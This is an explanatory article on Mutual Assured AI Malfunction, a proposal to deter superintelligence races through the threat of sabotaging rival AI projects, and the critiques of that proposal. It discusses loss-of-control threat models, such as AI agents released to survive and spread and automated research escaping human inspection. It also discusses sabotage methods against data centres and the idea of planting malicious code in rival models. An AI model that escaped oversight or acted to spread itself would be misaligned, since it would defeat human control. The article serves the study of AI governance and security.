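# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: the proposal to deter AI projects by threat of sabotage

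## Nuclear deterrence and the race to superintelligence

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that are building advanced artificial intelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) coined the term in *Superintelligence Strategy* for a condition in which any state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They modelled the name, and much of the reasoning, on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Supporters and critics of MAIM largely use the vocabulary of nuclear strategy, and part of their disagreement is about how nuclear deterrence worked.

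### Mutual assured destruction

A nuclear first strike might benefit the attacker if it destroyed all of the enemy's weapons, but not if enough survived to wreck the attacker's cities. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack a second-strike capability. During the Cold War, both superpowers spent heavily to make theirs secure, with submarines that were hard to find, missiles in hardened silos and mobile launchers. When two states both have a secure second-strike capability, neither gains by attacking first.

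Suppose a state owns 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 90 percent of them. The remaining 100, fired at cities, would still destroy the attacker as a functioning country. Now suppose the attacker has a missile defence that stops 95 percent of incoming warheads. It would be close to useless against the full arsenal, because 50 warheads would get through, but it would let through only five of the 100 that survived a surprise attack. An imperfect missile defence is therefore most useful to a state that strikes first, so its rival has good reason to see building one as preparation for an attack.

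This is the reasoning behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, each superpower realised that missile defences could upset the balance, and both responded by preserving their mutual vulnerability. The treaty originally allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site, against arsenals of thousands of warheads. The United States revived the idea of a full shield in the 1980s with the Strategic Defense Initiative, which never produced one, and withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

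Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, attributes the nuclear peace mainly to guaranteed retaliation. Mazarr acknowledges that both sides explored first-strike weapons and doctrines for fighting a nuclear war, but argues that their political leaders understood a large strike would be futile. On this account, each superpower kept the peace by threatening to retaliate if attacked, not by threatening to strike whenever the other grew stronger. MAD was also less safe than its logic suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to show how close the world came to nuclear war.

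### Red lines, denial and punishment

Deterrence means attaching a penalty to an action to make it less attractive, according to *Refining MAIM*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The deterring state draws a red line, which is the act it wants to prevent and will respond to. In the essay's example, the United States wants to deter China from invading Taiwan, and the red line is the start of a large-scale attack. The United States keeps its response deliberately vague, a policy called strategic ambiguity, but the threat includes military intervention and severe economic harm.

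For such a threat to work, China must be unable to take Taiwan without crossing a red line, the United States must be able to see the crossing, and Beijing must know where the line is. Beijing must also believe that Washington has the means and the will to respond. China's leaders must weigh losses against gains, and the losses they expect must be larger. An invasion fleet makes a fairly good red line because it is hard to hide or mistake for anything else. Slow pressure makes a bad one because a state can advance in steps so small that no single step seems worth a war, which strategists call "salami slicing".

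Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as missiles that could sink China's landing ships would. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would follow even if the act succeeded. Economic sanctions are the usual example, since they could leave China worse off even after a successful invasion. MAD relies almost entirely on punishment, because a retaliatory strike saves nobody in the country that launches it. Missile defence would have been a form of denial, but the two superpowers largely gave it up to keep punishment certain. MIRI, drawing on Mazarr's earlier work on deterrence, describes credible denial as often steadier and less escalatory than punishment. But denial has to make failure nearly certain, because the prospect of a delay may not deter a state that expects an enormous prize.

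An escalation ladder is an ordered list of responses, from mild to severe, that both sides can recognise. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, published one with 44 rungs in 1965. In the Taiwan case, the lower rungs might be diplomatic protest and sanctions, and the upper ones a naval deployment and open combat. A ladder gives the other side chances to back down. It also lets the deterring state show its resolve and test whether a mild measure is enough before trying a harsher one.

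Much of the disagreement over MAIM depends on the difference between preemptive and preventive attack. A preemptive attack responds to a strike that the attacker believes is imminent, such as an enemy missile launch, while a preventive attack responds to a danger that the attacker expects later. For example, in the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. China had not yet tested a bomb and could not have struck the United States with one, but the officials worried about what it would be able to do in later years.

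The political scientist James Fearon, whom Hendrycks and colleagues cite, explained the temptation of preventive attack in 1995. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, so a rival may prefer to fight while the odds are still good. This can happen even if neither state is irrational or especially aggressive.

### Superintelligence and loss of control

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They prefer the term to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they find too vague for policy. AI systems improve unevenly and can be very strong at some tasks while surprisingly weak at others, so there is no clear moment when AGI arrives.

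The military concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is mainly about pace. A superintelligence could speed up all later military innovation, and some of the results might upset the nuclear balance. A cyberweapon that disabled an enemy's power and water systems at once would be terrible, but the enemy would still have its nuclear submarines at sea. Other possible inventions would threaten the enemy's ability to launch a second strike. A state with AI that could track submarines, locate every mobile launcher or run a working missile defence could strike first with little to fear in return. The paper calls this position a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that one state could impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. It presents these weapons as possibilities and acknowledges that some important ones may be impossible to foresee now.

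The other danger is loss of control, which *Superintelligence Strategy* says could happen in several ways. Companies and armies might hand decisions to AI one at a time to keep up with competitors who move faster by doing so, until nobody can switch the systems off without wrecking the economy or the country's defences. One person might release a capable AI agent without safeguards and instruct it to survive and spread. The most important route for MAIM is an accident in automated research, in which AI systems improve faster than the people in charge can inspect them.

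Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research, in which many AIs together design the next generation of AI. The underlying idea goes back at least to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that a machine with human abilities would soon outstrip people. The mathematician I. J. Good later described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines redesign themselves in a rapid cycle. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the idea with a thought experiment. If one AI could do world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, 10,000 copies of it would, on paper, supply the labour of a million researchers. They then assume an overall speed-up of only ten times, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

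A discount this steep is sensible because researchers need computer chips to test their ideas, and copying a researcher doesn't add chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the speed of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing power). If the supply of chips stays fixed, finding better algorithms ten times as fast would require a hundredfold speed-up in labour. Ten thousand copies of a researcher are also worth less than one researcher who thinks 10,000 times as fast, for the same reason that a team of ten rarely does ten times the work of one person. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which further increases the labour needed.

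In late 2026, AI research was partly automated. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. A full recursion had not begun. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye asked two leading models each to invent a new training technique, and the better result achieved 15 percent of the gain from a technique that human researchers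 had devised.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people who start a recursion at full speed will likely lose control of it. They say that control has to hold from the first step, and that safeguards on present systems are only moderately reliable. The later stages also can't be tested at full scale without risking the loss of control that the test is meant to prevent. They offer no calculation to support their conclusion. Readers who expect safeguards to improve along with the systems will think the danger is lower, though probably not zero.

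### Fear of a rival's success and of its failure

Suppose the United States starts a recursion, using AI to develop more capable AI, and China does not. If the United States keeps control and reaches superintelligence, China faces a strategic monopoly. If the United States loses control, China shares in the disaster, because nothing would confine an escaped AI to one country. China has reason to fear both outcomes, and the United States would have the same reason if China went first. The state without the project would be reassured only if its rival failed to produce very powerful AI.

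Rivals of a country developing nuclear weapons mostly had no reason for this second fear, since a failed bomb project left them safer. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, was a partial exception, because its scientists worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and that calculations put the real risk lower. They doubt that governments in an AI race would be so strict. Officials who think that losing to a rival is worse than almost anything might accept a more than ten percent chance of catastrophe, and impose that risk on every other country.

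The strength of this argument depends on how quickly superintelligence emerges and is put to use. Mazarr expects it to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between a discovery and its use in factories or armies. In that case, no state would gain absolute dominance at a single moment, and its rivals would have no obvious last chance to act. METR's estimate is evidence that research has sped up, but faster research could still take years to produce military power. Mazarr also allows that perceptions matter about as much as facts. Leaders who believe a sudden jump is coming may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

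### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Congress created the USCC in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The proposal came first among the key recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted to approve. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition is closer to what others call superintelligence.

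The specific measures were more ordinary than the name suggests. The commissioners wanted the executive branch to have the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that lets the government have its orders filled first.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote partly in reply. They rejected a hands-off policy, which they said would arm terrorists and hostile states, and a voluntary pause, because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had called in 2023 for an international moratorium backed by force.) But they focused mostly on the proposed Manhattan Project for AI, which they pictured as a compound in the American desert, full of chips and top researchers, openly seeking a strategic monopoly.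 They argued that satellites would easily find the compound, that an enemy could attack it, and that many of its researchers would necessarily be Chinese nationals.

Hendrycks and colleagues added the desert compound themselves. The USCC recommendation names no site, and contracts with many companies could spread the work across many commercial data centres, which are harder to watch and to disable than one facility. The commissioners also wrote of American "leadership" in AGI, a milder aim than monopoly. Still, the main objection applies wherever the chips are, because a government that announces a race to surpass human minds at every task alerts its rivals to the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that China would act to stop the project before the United States either caused an accident or won the race and could dictate terms.

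## What the 2025 paper proposes

Hendrycks, one of the three men who made this prediction, was directing the Center for AI Safety and advising Elon Musk's company xAI on safety when the paper came out in March 2025. He still directed the center that September, when Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Schmidt, another of the three, now leads the rocket company Relativity Space, which NASA picked in June 2026 for a Mars orbiter mission, according to Kovac (2026), in *Ex-Google CEO's Relativity Space selected for upcoming NASA Mars orbiter mission*.

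In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI and put Wang at the centre of its AI work. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he is now Meta's chief AI officer and head of its Superintelligence Labs. In November 2026, Wang wrote that AI models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". One of the paper's three authors therefore now helps to run the kind of company that rivals might want to sabotage, while repeating the paper's warning about loss of control. Wang says the dangerous path is not inevitable, and points to Mark Zuckerberg's call for most computing power to go to serving customers instead of to AI that improves itself.

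The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists the strategy's three parts as deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. MAIM is the deterrence part and concerns the great powers. Nonproliferation would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other groups that threats don't deter. Competitiveness covers what a country should do with AI in the meantime, from making chips to writing laws for AI agents.

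### The strategies the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues reject three other strategies before proposing this one. Under the hands-off strategy, governments would put no limits on AI developers, chips or models. Companies would not have to test whether a model helps people make weapons, chip makers could sell to anyone who paid, and American firms could keep publishing the weights of their best models, the numbers learned in training that let anyone who has them run the model. Supporters say that AI helps defenders more than attackers, so wide access is safe. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is wrong for biology and critical infrastructure. Utilities can take months or years to install a software fix, and an AI that finds security holes quickly could exploit them in the meantime.

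Under a voluntary moratorium, states would stop AI development immediately, or once tests revealed a hazardous ability such as advanced hacking. The authors see two problems with this. Militaries want such abilities, and a treaty wouldn't help much if neither side could check on the other, because each would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. Their objection is to the moratorium being voluntary, and Hendrycks and Khoja later argued that wary rivals would accept a halt only if they could detect and stop violations. They see MAIM as a route to such a halt.

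The monopoly strategy is the Manhattan Project for AI. A gentler variant is an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, but according to the paper, policymakers have shown less interest in it. Besides the risk of attack, Hendrycks (2025), in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, raises practical objections to an American project. Many researchers could not get a security clearance, and protecting the work against a superpower's spies would take time and money that the project needed for AI. In an interview on the Lawfare podcast, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks also argued that a plan to race ahead and then dictate terms needs a large lead, and that by March 2025 China had greatly narrowed the gap.

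The authors call what remains a multipolar strategy: several powers keep advanced AI, and none of them gets a monopoly.

### The argument in four steps

The case for MAIM comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state that builds and controls superintelligence threatens the survival of its rivals, and a state that loses control of it threatens everyone.
2. Rivals can find out about such a project and disable it.
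3. Anyone who starts such a project must therefore expect rivals to disable it before it succeeds.
4. States that expect this will not make a bid for dominance.

The first premise does not require the leading state to have hostile intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. This is Fearon's problem of the rising state that can't commit itself to future restraint. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published the week the paper was released, applies the premise in both directions. If Beijing were on the verge of superintelligence, Washington might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might do the same to an American project. The essay singles out Putin as having little chance of getting there first. A state in that position loses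 nothing, at least in AI, by sabotaging other states' projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja base the second premise on how companies build AI today. A leading project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax by the standards of a well-funded intelligence service. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. The premise could weaken if any of these conditions changed.

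The third premise is that leaders recognise the position their states are in. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM needs no treaty because this recognition is enough, and they call MAIM the default condition. But in March 2025 Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that this described where the world might be later, and that China was probably not yet aware of the idea. More officials would first have to accept what Schmidt calls the "San Francisco school", the view that AI could become extremely powerful within the decade.

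Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument slightly differently, into three claims and two conclusions, and summarises it as a prediction that countries will forcibly stop their rivals from racing. This is a prediction of attacks, whereas the fourth step above is a prediction of restraint. The two are compatible only in the way that all deterrence is, because nobody makes a bid if rivals would attack whoever did. If the theory works perfectly, no sabotage occurs. Critics dispute whether the last step follows from the others.

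The resemblance to MAD is looser than the name implies. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the acronym was mostly an allusion. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM a rival acts first to stop a project it sees as an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that MAIM needs no secure second strike. They also argue that it doesn't depend on attribution (knowing who carried out an attack), since a builder who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back no matter who might commit it. In the terms of nuclear strategy, this is mainly deterrence by denial, since the builder loses the project and, for the most part, nothing else.

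### Which projects would provoke an attack

Rivals could not sensibly threaten every data centre, so the proposal needs a way to identify what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls a destabilizing AI project, one that rivals believe could give its owner dominance or escape its owner's control. An appendix advises officials to watch for particular capabilities rather than use AGI as the test, and treats three as critical: expert-level skill in virology, highly sophisticated cyberattack, and fully autonomous AI research.

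Not all dangerous AI capabilities would lead to sabotage. An AI with expert knowledge of viruses would mainly help terrorists, and Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that it would give superpowers a reason to cooperate, much as they did when they banned biological weapons. Some forms of cyberattack might provoke sabotage, but Hendrycks was more worried about anything that weakened a rival's second strike.

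Autonomous research could produce all the other capabilities, and it is the clearest red line. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation by themselves, disruption would "clearly be warranted". The partly automated research of late 2026 has not crossed that line, because people still direct it. But a company that already uses AI for most of its research could begin a recursion just by removing the remaining people.

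### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "maiming attack" for any attack that disables a rival's AI project, whether covert or open, digital or physical. It arranges the options on an escalation ladder that begins with espionage, in which intelligence agencies learn what a rival is building and how far it has got. Spying damages nothing, but the higher rungs depend on it because a state can't sensibly attack a project it knows nothing about.

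The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers interfere with the work so that the finished AI performs badly. "Superintelligence Strategy" compares this with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Training a large model is unpredictable even without tampering, so the builder may blame bad luck or bad engineering. That limits the diplomatic damage, but the attack may then fail as a warning, because a team that blames a software bug learns nothing about its rival's resolve.

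If covert sabotage is too slow or too weak, a state can escalate to an overt cyberattack that disrupts a data centre or the services it depends on. The builder can't miss the disruption, so the state sends a message as well as delaying the project.

The fourth rung is kinetic attack, meaning physical force against data centres. The authors think some leaders would consider it if all milder measures had failed and they believed a rival was about to dominate or destroy the world. But they say such attacks are probably unnecessary, and Hendrycks described them to Frazier and colleagues as "pretty needless", because cyberattacks could sabotage a project with less risk of war.

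The top rung is broader hostilities. A state in dire circumstances might threaten things unrelated to AI, or start to climb the existing military escalation ladder with its rival. Only this rung works mainly by punishment, since the builder would stand to lose much more than the project. Between nuclear powers, the existing ladder ends in nuclear war, so this rung involves the same threat as MAD.

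### Why the authors think protection fails

Hendrycks and colleagues say that no current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, so a state determined to have a monopoly might try to guard against sabotage by burying its data centre. They estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long as a standard build, or six to ten years if a standard build takes two. Total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars, and money spent on digging would not be available for chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling the small facilities buried so far, and replacing its chips later would be very awkward.

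Money is a weaker obstacle than it looked in March 2025. Lichtenberg reports that Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, driven largely by AI infrastructure. Two or three years of spending at that level would cover the sort of sum the authors had in mind, and a superpower could spend more. The delay is harder to overcome. A state that spent several extra years building underground could fall behind rivals who kept building on the surface, and those rivals could interfere throughout construction.

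Building under rock doesn't stop insiders or hackers either. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the United States was "basically an open book" to China on AI, and that Chinese nationals made up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at the leading American laboratories. The worry was that the Chinese government could put pressure on them through their relatives in China, not that they were already spies. Dismissing them would gut the workforce, and requiring clearances for everyone or moving the whole staff to a guarded site might do the same. Hendrycks expected security of this standard to take many years and to make the United States much less competitive.

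### Keeping the standoff stable

The 2025 paper proposes measures to support the default condition because it may not stay stable by itself. These measures would serve a purpose somewhat like that of the ABM Treaty in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a minimal form of MAIM, which needs no new treaties, from more stable forms that include verification and enforcement.

One measure is to make the escalation ladder clear in advance. If both sides know that sabotage of AI projects is a possible response to a bid for dominance, neither should mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a general war. Each side's readiness to act has to be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. A state that kept its readiness secret could stop a project but would not deter others from starting one.

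The paper also proposes developing better cyberattacks. This sounds destabilising, but the paper argues that a government with poor cyber options that saw a rival close to superintelligence would have to choose between accepting the result and firing missiles. The Time essay therefore calls on the United States to expand its offensive cyber capabilities and its surveillance of rival programmes.

Companies would also place large data centres far from cities. The precedent is "city avoidance", the nuclear planners' idea of aiming weapons at military sites instead of populations. An attack on a data centre in a town might harm people nearby, and if the two shared a power plant, attacking the plant would cut off the town's electricity. A government is more likely to treat such harm as an attack on the nation. An attacker could stop an AI project at a remote site with its own power supply without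 doing much other damage.

The proposal includes controls on chips because deterrence works only if the people under threat weigh the consequences. An extremist group with a large stock of smuggled chips might not care about losing them or about what happened afterwards. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore aims to keep destabilizing capabilities in the hands of states that can be deterred.

Inspections would also reduce the risk that a rival attacks the wrong target. Most data centres run ordinary services, and a state that relied on spies alone might not be able to tell these from a secret recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand access. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. Human inspectors who read a company's code would learn its secrets, so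 they propose that AI systems do the reading. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* describes a version in which the AI inspector could send out only a single bit, a yes or no on whether the site complied. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this is speculative. Such inspections might become more important if algorithms improve so much that a dangerous project no longer needs an enormous building that satellites can find.

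States might go further and set up joint off-switches, which would let them shut down a data centre by an agreed procedure. A dispute would then not have to begin with one state secretly breaking into another's machines. Joint off-switches would require more trust, or at least more verification, than anything else on the list.

Finally, the paper proposes that states reach understandings not to fortify their AI projects. Even a rumour of a half-buried data centre could persuade a rival that its chance to act was running out, though the data centre itself might be expensive and vulnerable. The same reasoning applies to missile defence. This measure would leave companies vulnerable to foreign governments, which is in tension with the advice in the nonproliferation part to protect model weights. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks responds by proposing security that stops terrorists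 and insiders, level three or four on a five-level scale, without prioritising level five, which is security against the best state hackers.

### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

The nonproliferation part copies the methods governments use for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Compute security treats advanced chips like uranium. Governments would keep records of who owns them, enforce export controls with heavier penalties, inspect data centres, monitor them with tamper-evident cameras, and confirm that owners had taken old chips out of use. Some protections could be added by updating the chips' software, without redesigning the chips. Hendrycks argues in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* that great powers would accept such controls out of self-interest. The United States wants Russia to keep track of its own fissile material, and each power has a similar interest in its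 rivals keeping track of their chips.

Information security keeps the weights of the most capable models from leaking. The third element, AI security, covers the safeguards built into AI products. DNA synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens, and AI companies would likewise detect and refuse requests that could help someone cause mass casualties. Hendrycks thought in March 2025 that this took little effort, and told Frazier and colleagues that testing a chatbot for such misuse before release took about a week.

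The paper's recommendations on competitiveness are for a world in which nobody may race to superintelligence but other competition continues. The paper recommends that the United States make more advanced chips at home, because so much of its supply comes from Taiwan, which China might invade. It also recommends bringing AI into weapons and military command with care, giving AI agents a legal framework, and preparing for the political effects of rapid automation. Hendrycks assumed in the interview that companies would not slow down voluntarily, and wanted rivalry to move into robotics, chips and drones. The authors have in mind something like the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, which continued for decades after both had given up hope of a nuclear monopoly.

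### How the standoff would end

MAIM is meant to gain time. Hendrycks and Khoja say it should hold off destabilizing projects "for some years", until states can move to a deterrence regime they can verify more reliably. They expect the threat of sabotage to get states to make this move, because governments rarely accept intrusive inspections without a strong reason.

The conclusion of *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a later period of détente, in which AI has spread through the economy, countries have become richer, and their leaders see more to gain from trade and less from confrontation. States could then permit an intelligence recursion, provided that it was slow, several countries supervised it, they tolerated very little risk, and they negotiated in advance how to share the benefits. The authors therefore oppose a hurried attempt by one state to build superintelligence, but not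 superintelligence itself.

"Superintelligence Strategy" gives this multilateral stage only a few sentences, with no date and no named supervising institution. The hard problems from the rest of the paper would all recur. Somebody would have to decide how much risk was acceptable, check that no participant was running a faster recursion elsewhere, and persuade countries outside the project that they would get their share. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that such a project would come "much later on". Until then, the plan depends on every capable state staying below the red line, including states that believe they could win.

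## Whether threats of sabotage can deter

States that believe they could win a race to superintelligence will hold back only if the threat of sabotage works on them. David Abecassis, who wrote the essay on MAIM that MIRI published in April 2025, tested the proposal against a checklist drawn from the literature on deterrence. A threat should work when all of these are true:

1. The state cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
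2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can also communicate clearly where the line is.
4. The state under threat believes that the deterrer can carry out the threat.
5. The state under threat believes that the deterrer would do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the net gain from going ahead.
7. The leaders under threat respond to costs and benefits.

Abecassis thinks Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang frame the strategic problem correctly, because great powers won't passively accept the consequences of a rival's AI. But he finds problems with every item on the list, and he thinks the worst is the lack of a clear line that rivals can monitor.

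### Intelligence recursion as the red line

Abecassis objects that an intelligence recursion, the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja defend, is the latest point at which a rival could react. In nuclear diplomacy, "breakout" means going from permitted work to a usable bomb, and the longer it takes, the safer other countries are. With AI, breakout could be very quick. A company with AI that writes software by itself, which no government would treat as a provocation, might need only a few more steps to produce a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

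A builder could also cross the line so gradually that nobody could say when it happened. A laboratory might start by having people approve every experiment that the AIs propose. A year later they might approve only the expensive ones, and a year after that they might read a weekly summary and rarely object. No single change looks like the start of a recursion, but by the end the AIs are in effect doing the research alone. A foreign spy would have to find out whether the staff still made real decisions, and the staff might disagree about that. Delaney describes a similar case in which the United States adds computing power and enlarges its training runs bit by bit, so that China never sees a jump big enough to justify an attack.

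Drawing the line earlier, at AI capable of running a recursion, has its own problems, according to Abecassis. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a company that builds a better programming assistant will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, such as finding security holes. A finished model can also improve considerably through further training, or through software that lets it work on long tasks as an agent. The line would therefore have to cover much ordinary commercial work, but Hendrycks and colleagues want ordinary competition to continue. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier still, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, and give up some of the benefits of AI.

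### How long a recursion would take

Hendrycks has written that a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. Abecassis answers that others find a much faster recursion plausible, one too fast for a rival to identify and respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time.

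Even a recursion that takes months may leave a rival little time to respond. In April 2025, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was only about six months behind the United States. Suppose that the United States then starts a recursion at the pace of the 2025 paper's thought experiment, a decade of progress in a year, while China continues at normal speed. After two months the United States has made 20 months of progress and China has made two, so the gap has grown from six months to 24. Chinese officials could easily spend those two months confirming the intelligence, agreeing on a response and waiting to see whether some mild sabotage had worked. A fast recursion would therefore put leaders under pressure to skip the milder steps on the escalation ladder.

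MAIM needs a recursion of moderate speed. If the recursion is too fast, Delaney notes, China may not notice until too late, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead, so China would have little reason to attack. Delaney expects something in between, lasting months to years, and thinks China would probably have time to respond. If a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as the line, Hendrycks and Khoja say, the inspections that MAIM calls for could help states commit to earlier lines with wider margins.

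### Watching the line and announcing it

The fallback assumes that the inspections exist. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to obtain them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a crossing it can't detect, and it would need the inspections to detect one. To get them, it might have to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, such as ordinary data centres or assets outside AI altogether. Abecassis knows of no precedent for this, expects states to resist it as blackmail, and thinks any openness gained this way would need very careful checking.

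There are a few limited ways out of the circle. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with spying, which poor security at AI companies makes easy, and to add inspections later. A state could also tie its threat to something visible. One defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested threatening any project that tried to build a large underground data centre. Satellites might well spot the digging, but the state would then be threatening to attack a construction site because of what its owner might do there years later. That is harder to justify than attacking a recursion in progress. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that watching rival projects is generally harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

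Hendrycks and Khoja deny that states have to communicate a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have never specified how destructive, yet no enemy has taken down the power grid. Laws that require "reasonable" behaviour also constrain people without defining the word. Delaney adds that nobody has told Russia exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, however, that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would be useless, and they want states to clarify their lines through continuing talks. If talks fail, the first acts of sabotage would show the builder that it had gone too far.

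In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller of RAND gives some support to this view. An explicit red line makes a threat more believable, but an opponent also learns from it how close it can safely come. A vaguer threat might keep the opponent further away. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options, and over the past decade American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out explicit threats.

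However, these examples differ from MAIM in several ways. Everyone would recognise a nationwide blackout, and a country loses very little by staying far from that line and leaving the American grid alone in peacetime. The leading AI companies, by contrast, are all moving towards automated research because it is profitable, and staying well back from the line would mean giving up the work that keeps them competitive. Vague laws work partly because a court can settle what "reasonable" meant, but there is no court to which China and the United States would both submit a dispute over whether a recursion had begun. American policy on Taiwan is deliberately vague mostly about the response, whereas MAIM would be vague about the trigger, which is riskier because a state could cross the line without knowing it.

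Ambiguity can make a builder cautious, and Hendrycks and Khoja are right that deterrence doesn't require a bright line. But ambiguity doesn't show a cautious builder where to stop or help the rival decide when to act.

### Sabotage that only delays

Denial works only if the targeted project is nearly certain to fail, and Abecassis doubts that sabotage could guarantee this. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the model for this sort of attack, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware varies from site to site and belongs to different organisations, which could limit an attack's reach, and operators who notice an attack can switch machines off before it spreads. In the exercises Abecassis had seen, each side's sabotage slowed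 the other's project but did not stop it.

A delay might still be enough if it is longer than the leader's lead. A country that is six months ahead and loses nine months to sabotage is no longer ahead and can't expect a monopoly. Delaney also suggests that China could hide malicious code in American models, or merely claim that it had, so that the United States would hesitate to trust them for military work. But a rival that relied on delay would have to keep attacking, and each attack would risk discovery and escalation.

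Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a different objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a commentary that RAND published on March 13, 2025, about a week after the proposal. They wrote, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by suffering a MAIM attack, because it loses the project either way. On this reasoning, even a believable threat gives a state no reason to stop, since it would keep the project if the sabotage failed.

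Whether a threat of sabotage deters a state depends on what the state must give up to comply and how much damage the attack would do. If the red line forbids only a recursion, a state that respects it keeps its data centres and goes on selling AI services. A serious attack could deprive it of both, so it would lose much less by obeying. If the likely attack is covert interference that spoils one training run, the RAND argument mostly holds, because the state risks little by trying.

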